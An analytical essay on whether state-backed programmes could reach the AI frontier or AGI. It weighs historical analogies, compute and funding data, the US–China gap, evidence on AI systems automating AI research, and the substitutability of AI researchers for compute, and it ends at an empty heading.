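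Japan's choice of logic programming looked reasonable in 1982. Companies were starting to sell programs that applied experts' rules, and the United States and Britain were worried enough to launch large computing programmes of their own. Their alarm was evidence of Japan's ambition, but not evidence that logic programming would work. Backing neural networks instead might not have saved the project either, since the computers and datasets of the 1980s were far too small to demonstrate what neural networks could do.

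Today's approach has a better record than logic programming had. Language models can already converse and translate, and their abilities have tended to grow as their losses fell, while the Japanese machines got faster without gaining the abilities that mattered. But the Japanese project met its schedule and technical target and still missed its goal, and a ministry that judged an AGI programme by its chips or training loss could make the same mistake.

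The American "war on cancer" had the same weakness. In 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon, and Congress greatly expanded cancer research. But cancer is many diseases, and scientists did not yet know the basic genetic causes of most of them, so the extra money could not produce a cure by a set date. Wellerstein says the programme looks like a failure because cancer remains a major killer, though this is perhaps unfair, since researchers learned a great deal and doctors can now treat many cancers.

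### What the Soviet Union gained by going second

Soviet physicists had studied fission before the war, but Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima, which showed that a bomb was possible. A few days later the US Army published an official account of the Manhattan Project that described the main methods of making bomb material. Spies supplied much more, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

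The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after it began working at full scale. The Americans had taken about three years, without an example to follow. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, which had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium for itself. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Knowing what had worked spared Soviet physicists many dead ends, but the country still had to build the kind of factories that had taken most of the American budget.

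A state that wants to match today's frontier is in a position similar to the Soviet Union's when it was building its bomb, with some advantages. Open-weight models and distillation give it more help than a bomb design gave the Soviet physicists. But it still needs chips, which it cannot download, just as the Soviet Union needed uranium and reactors. Its timing is also less favorable, because the atomic bomb changed little in four years, while the AI frontier would advance in that time.

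Copying also meant putting off a lighter and more powerful bomb that Soviet physicists had ideas for. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, insisted on the American design because it was known to work. The physicists tested their own design in 1951. In 1955, three years after the Americans, they tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, having worked out its central idea largely by themselves. Building the copy had given them plants, materials and experience they needed for their own designs.

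## What money and state backing have bought so far

Since 2023, companies and governments have spent heavily trying to reach the AI frontier. If frontier AI is a known engineering target, those with enough money, chips and experienced staff should usually succeed. Because nobody has built AGI yet, their record is mainly evidence about matching today's frontier.

### What a US national project could add

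Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that a US national project could carry out. They started from the Manhattan Project's peak cost, 0.4 percent of American GDP or about $122 billion today, and from NASA's peak share during Apollo, 0.8 percent or about $244 billion. Spending the higher sum each year for three years leads to this calculation:

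1. About 80 percent of the money buys hardware, and each year's chips do 30 percent more calculation per dollar than the last year's.
2. Together the chips can do about 3.4 × 10^22 operations a second at the low precision assumed for training.
3. Running them for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed gives about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

For a second estimate, Berg and Ho assumed that the project would pool the chips Nvidia was likely to sell in the United States anyway. This gave 27 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on a 2022 Nvidia chip, and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was possible by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times larger than any run before mid-2025, and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

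Companies have since outspent this imaginary project. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their combined budget is almost three times the Apollo-level one, though not all of it pays for AI and the four firms compete with one another. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026. At that rate, Nvidia would ship the 27 million in the earlier estimate in about 14 months.

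A government could therefore add more through its legal powers than through its budget. Berg and Ho calculate that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, worth about a year of progress. The training run would also need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts usually take about five years to build, but the government could redirect gas plants that companies already plan and use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. It could also remove permitting obstacles. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* blames overlapping authorities for slowing the construction of American power lines and data centres, and suggests building on federal land in the West.

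Some delays would remain even with these powers. Berg and Ho warn that a jump of this size needs a series of smaller preparatory runs, which take time however many chips are available. Training text would also be severely scarce. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pre-training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, or 27 times the text in the de-duplicated Common Crawl.

### Companies that tried to catch up

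The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single scale. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores and estimates of training compute. The scores have margins of error several points wide.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
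| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | no estimate | 155.1 |

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case of a company using money to reach the frontier. Musk founded it in 2023 with researchers from laboratories such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it raised about $12 billion in 2024. It built its first large computing cluster, Colossus, in just over four months; even 16 months would have been fast. By July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, which was then three months old. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month using perhaps an eighth of the compute, so xAI's larger training run did not give it a clear lead.

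DeepSeek reached a similar level of performance with far less money. It released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, although OpenAI had not published its method. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for the work. DeepSeek's $6 million figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model. If final runs took the same share of its compute spending as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek would have spent about $27 million to $62 million on compute, not counting salaries. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with about an eighth of the compute.

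R1 is strong evidence that a capable team can reproduce a new method once someone else has shown that it works, but weaker evidence that its developers had caught up in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed only in mid-2026, when models such as Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had been buying from Anthropic.

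Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and did worse. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and it postponed the largest of them. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, and recruited researchers from its rivals. Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored about as well as the models OpenAI and Anthropic had released that February. The recovery suggests that Meta had lacked people and organization rather than money, although it was also buying more chips at the time.

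Experienced people are not enough by themselves either. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and by December it had an open-weight model comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Mistral has not matched the frontier since, and its largest funding round of 2025 raised only €1.7 billion. The American start-up Inflection had well-known founders, $1.3 billion and thousands of Nvidia's best chips, but it had not found a lasting business when Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

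The companies that succeeded had enough chips for serious experiments and a team that could work out what others had left unpublished. Some probably also trained on their rivals' outputs. Judging by these cases, matching the frontier looks like an engineering target, but a difficult one, because a well-funded company can lose a year through poor execution.

### Programmes in smaller countries

The United Arab Emirates was an early test of state funding. In September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the updated R1 used 20 months later, but Falcon was much weaker. Its performance generally fell between that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later Emirati reasoning model, K2 Think, started from Alibaba's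 open-weight Qwen.

In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete in building AI models that reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign ones. It promised them chips and data, and planned to drop the weaker teams at regular reviews. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, partly because its model contained a component from Qwen. Requiring a fully domestic model makes catching up harder, because teams can't use some of the work that others have already done.

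In 2024, India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, much of it to subsidize chips for companies and researchers. Sarvam, the first company it chose to build a national language model, released a model based on one of Mistral's in 2025 and others trained from scratch in 2026. India's five-year budget and Mistral's 2025 funding round together equal about a month of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. These governments also want models that handle local languages and keep data at home, so their programmes are weak evidence of what a state could achieve by concentrating its resources on the frontier.

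### What Beijing directs and what companies do

China is the only state besides the United States with companies close to the frontier. American Affairs describes a central government that supplies money, infrastructure and standards, while provinces compete to attract companies:

- The national AI investment fund holds 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and requires provinces to add their own money.
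- The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme sends work from coastal cities to data centres in western provinces with cheap power.
- Local governments issue vouchers that typically repay 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute.

Private companies build most of the leading models. Alibaba alone has promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years, more than six times the national fund. The state also failed to anticipate the main advances. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Beijing made AI a national priority in 2017 and helped Chinese companies dominate facial recognition. ChatGPT then showed that they had fallen behind in language models. China's leaders seemed surprised when DeepSeek succeeded in 2025. Local authorities later began to screen its potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly had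 to surrender their passports.

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is aiming at AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, says it is, citing city and provincial programmes, an institute in Beijing and the national "AI+" plan of August 2025. But the Chinese term he translates as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that a People's Daily article used that sense to explain an important Politburo statement from 2023. Industry ministry projects under the same label aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk wrote before the AI+ plan, but the plan's numerical targets are for adoption, such as 90 percent integration in six areas by 2030.

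American Affairs concludes that China's central government has not yet chosen a single path. The country has mobilized to build infrastructure and spread AI through its economy, but it has not concentrated its chips and best researchers in one project, so its record cannot show how well such a project would perform.

### How chips limit China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, according to Epoch AI. It will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each rated at roughly a seventh of the computing power. Its immediate shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own 2028 memory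 supply would raise that only to about 11 percent. By then the weaker performance of each chip will matter more, because US export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the finest circuits.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that shows what domestic chips can support. Builders began clearing the site in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. By August 2026 the centre held about 81,000 H100 equivalents, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

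Chinese developers still depend on foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. Companies also rent chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, relays a report that Zhipu delayed releases after Washington tightened the rules on such rentals. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, which would weaken the case that China needs foreign chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats Meituan's claim as unverified.

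Chinese AI companies are also short of capital. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that five American companies will make about $764 billion in capital investments in 2026, and four Chinese companies $102 billion. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less revenue to spend on their next models.

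RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that Chinese companies can still produce good models because export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A company may have enough chips for one large run but too few for experiments and customers. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute was one to two orders of magnitude greater and that serving existing customers used up most of what his team had.

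### How far behind are they?

The most capable open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the length of the lag depends on how it is measured. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

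Users may not notice the lag in ordinary work. For El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), testers asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The lag is larger for harder tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

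Stating the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage can be misleading. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Heffernan cites a similar figure, 2.7 percent, which comes from a ranking of models by which answers people prefer. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. If those points work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so dividing one score by the other is not a useful measure of ability.

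At the January summit, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. His company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, so he had little commercial reason to say this. The lag in months could still be steady, because the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster. By late November, Tom's Hardware was suggesting that the lag could grow to nine months.

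### Does copying show an ability to lead?

Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover roughly half of it through distillation. The 13-month figure is plausible. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 16-fold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about 14 months. The effect of distillation is harder to establish, because smuggled chips, published research and efficient engineering could also explain why the actual lag is shorter.

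Anthropic likewise attributes China's position to distillation and gaps in export controls. It says that closing off both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, though as a competitor it would benefit from that policy. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Late 2026 offers a partial test, since American companies have improved their defences against distillation. But the US government tightened the chip rules in the same period, so if China's lag grew, it would be unclear which measure had caused it. If the lag stayed small despite both measures, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers can advance without distilling American models.

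Success without distillation would still show only that a follower can keep up along a known route. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, told the Beijing summit that Chinese teams quickly replicate a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. He was optimistic that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years, but he said China needed more chips and more people willing to bet on new paradigms. He thought Chinese laboratories invested much less in unproven areas such as continual learning. Lin put the odds of a Chinese lead at 20 percent and called that optimistic.

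Lin also said that Alibaba's chip designers asked him in 2021 which model architecture to plan for, because a new chip took three years to produce. He did not dare to answer. The transformer was still the standard design three years later, and he regrets not pushing harder for it.

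## How much AI research AI systems now do

Yao thought China had too few people willing to bet on new paradigms. AI systems that write code, run experiments and carry out projects that people have defined would help a state match today's frontier or improve the current recipe. To make up for the shortage Yao described, in China or anywhere else, and find an idea that AGI may still require, they would also have to choose questions and form new ideas. Most measurements of how much AI research these systems do come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems they are measuring, and outsiders have checked only some of the results.

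### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the share of lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Those records have gaps, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people probably typed less than a fifth of the code. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

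The amount of code produced is a poor measure of the amount of research done. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of this work would not otherwise have happened. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The extra code also made human review a bottleneck.

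In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. By October, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the October answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

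A controlled trial would be more convincing, but such trials have become hard to run. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but that the trial could no longer reliably measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Others ran agents on several tasks at once, which made their hours hard to count.

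### Running and optimizing experiments

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

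The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is. Engineers have already optimized the code for frontier training runs, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative. It shows a very large improvement in 11 months, but on a task that suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a clock and a set of checks can score every attempt.

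Agents have also multiplied the labour available for experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers who ran experiments ran a record number per person in August, though available compute had also grown.

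Naam points out that at OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. The extra tokens may still have been useful, since agents also monitor training runs and repair infrastructure, and counting experiments doesn't measure their value. But research output clearly grew far less than token use. Limited compute for experiments is one possible reason.

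### Carrying out a defined project

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

OpenAI measured success by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to agents. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. OpenAI later put the success rate for tasks of this length at 35 percent. If people were still stepping in as often, agents were completing fewer than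 18 percent of these tasks unaided.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* describes OpenAI's September chart as roughly flat. The company's later figures make that harder to defend, because success on four-to-eight-hour tasks had almost tripled since March. His related point, that agents need help on much shorter tasks than coding tests would suggest, has held up better. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate could fall as they delegate harder ones, even if the agents are improving.

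Anthropic rates AI involvement in its own research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL4 or AL3, where people direct the AI closely. No measured area had reached AL5, where an AI system would also identify the problem itself.

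"Leads" therefore describes how Claude carries out a task, and people may still have chosen it. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The effect on speed is also smaller than readers might infer from the headline. If the work Claude leads had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, they could do about 35 percent more. Any help with the remaining work would add to that.

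Anthropic's strongest published example of AI doing a whole research project concerns an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. Agents running on Claude proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, and closed 97 percent. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 percent, the humans' result would be a score of about 65 percent and the agents' a score above 79.

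The comparison favours the agents in some respects. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, though their compute cost only about $18,000. Nobody knows how far the researchers would have got in 800 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, possibly because it was fitted too closely to the small models and the particular score.

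Chan and colleagues also cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a major conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences they are attached to, and passing review does not show that other researchers found the paper useful.

### Choosing the question and forming the idea

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. That share is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI provides clearer evidence when it says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

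Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher at the company, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

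These results do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42 percent of the time overall. The improvement is evidence about the small decisions that make up an investigation, but not about whether a model would have chosen a worthwhile question to investigate.

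Anthropic argues that automating routine research may be enough to speed up progress greatly, even if people keep choosing the direction. This is because, it says, breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The argument is a good one about improving existing methods, but it doesn't help a state that is waiting for another such breakthrough. Anthropic also admits that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods and architectures could give models the judgement they lack.

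### Mathematics as a test of invention

The best evidence that AI systems can form new ideas comes from open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Naam, about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, about as many as 440 people would work in a year at 2,000 hours each.

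Naam and Patel both describe the problem as solved. Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians.

A proof that passes Lean's check is almost certainly valid for the statement written in Lean. Mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result matters, which usually depends on whether others can use it. With so many manuscripts, this work will take much longer than checking the logic.

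If the Navier–Stokes proof is right, it becomes much harder to argue that AI systems only recombine familiar solutions. A difficult proof often requires new intermediate ideas, and people had failed for decades to find the ones this proof needed. But mathematicians had already stated the problem, whereas researchers who want machines to learn as efficiently as people have no such statement to prove.

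### From proofs to experiments

Patel argues that AI systems will soon succeed at AI research as they have in mathematics, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* on the blog Noahpinion. He thinks the two fields are surprisingly similar, because both reward persistence and contain many easy discoveries that nobody has made yet. Models went from failing at four-digit addition to the Navier–Stokes result in about three years, so he expects a similarly sudden improvement at AI research.

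AI research differs from mathematics mainly in how researchers find out whether an idea works. In mathematics, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, checking an answer is easier than finding one, so an AI system's thousand bad attempts matter little if it also makes a good one. In AI research, testing a new training method means training a model with it.

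Suppose agents propose 1,000 new methods, one of which would improve a frontier model. If these were proofs, a proof checker would reject all 999 bad ones. But if 5 percent of the bad methods pass small experiments, about 50 will remain along with the good one, and the laboratory will need larger experiments to tell them apart. The good method may also fail the small experiments if its benefit appears only at scale, as the transformer's largest benefits did. More agents would produce more candidates without making the experiments more accurate.

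Some AI research is nearly as easy to check as mathematics. Researchers can quickly measure whether a program runs faster or a model reaches a lower loss with the same compute, and Chan and colleagues note that agents can test many such changes themselves. AI systems' success in mathematics is therefore most likely to carry over to improving existing methods, and least likely to carry over to developing the abilities that critics say are missing, such as continual learning, for which researchers have no quick and trustworthy score. A test that needed little compute and predicted those abilities in large models would make AI research much more like mathematics, but inventing one is itself a research problem.

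### Has AI research sped up?

If AI systems were contributing a great deal, models should be improving faster than before. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The version METR saw was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but accepted that the true figure might be above two.

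METR's November assessment relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the growth in scores before and since October 2025. The table includes further results from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
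| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration and other causes for the rest, but this split is very uncertain. By this estimate, if the pace doubled, AI would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August.

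The index may also exaggerate the change, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's interviews suggest that most of the benefit still came from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Faster progress at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that AI helps people improve the recipe, but it does not show that AI can replace the people who choose what to try.

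A faster pace also does not mean that the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or compute only if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. Naam thinks the feedback is five to ten times too weak. Both calculations predate METR's assessment, and the 9 percent figure relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, a kind of evidence that METR has found unreliable.

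Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish the share of their technical advances that AI systems produced. This would be more useful than the share of code or tokens, especially if it separated ideas that AI systems originated from ideas they only implemented. Anthropic is reluctant to publish such detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment, saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

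## Can more AI researchers make up for limited compute?

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and both the tests and the researchers themselves need chips to run. If a shortage of experiments limits progress, a state that buys an enormous AI workforce will get far fewer inventions than the size of the workforce suggests. This matters mainly for reaching and surpassing AGI, because a follower trying to match today's frontier can skip many tests that the leaders have already run.

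### What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution measures how far one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. Economists often assume that it stays the same however much of each input a producer uses, which gives this formula:

output = (w × K^s + (1 − w) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, w is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the two weights are equal and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so its output is 1. It then multiplies its labour by 1,000 without adding compute.

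- If σ is 0.5, s is −1. The compute term stays at 0.5 while the labour term shrinks to 0.0005. Output is 1/0.5005, or just under 2, and no amount of extra labour can raise it above 2.
- If σ is 2, s is 0.5. The labour term grows to half the square root of 1,000, or 15.8. Adding the 0.5 for compute and squaring the sum gives about 266.

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
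|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | about 30 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits progress. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and a laboratory with enough AI researchers could keep speeding up on the chips it already had, provided that ideas did not get harder to find too quickly.

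### Opposite answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Companies tend to buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is above 1 when a company more than doubles its compute per employee, and below 1 when it increases compute per employee by less than that.

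Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed supply of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. They divided each company's research compute by the compute in its training runs, which gives the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. If both grow 100-fold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they cannot replace an input. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable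 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Raw compute is the right measure if a small run can show that a new method will work in the largest model. If only a nearly full-sized run can show this, the number of frontier-sized experiments matters instead, and a laboratory can't increase that number through better software. The data slightly favor this second, more pessimistic case, because adjusting for the size of training runs changed the estimate greatly. The adjustment should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure.

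The results also vary with the sample and the method.

| Data used | Elasticity, counting raw compute | Elasticity, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. At 0.89, research output could still grow about 300-fold before reaching the ceiling, so the practical difference would appear late.

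A more serious fault is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error of the same factor throughout would not distort the results. But a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu accept that this assumption could make their pessimistic estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the one-third ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in that year.

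### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

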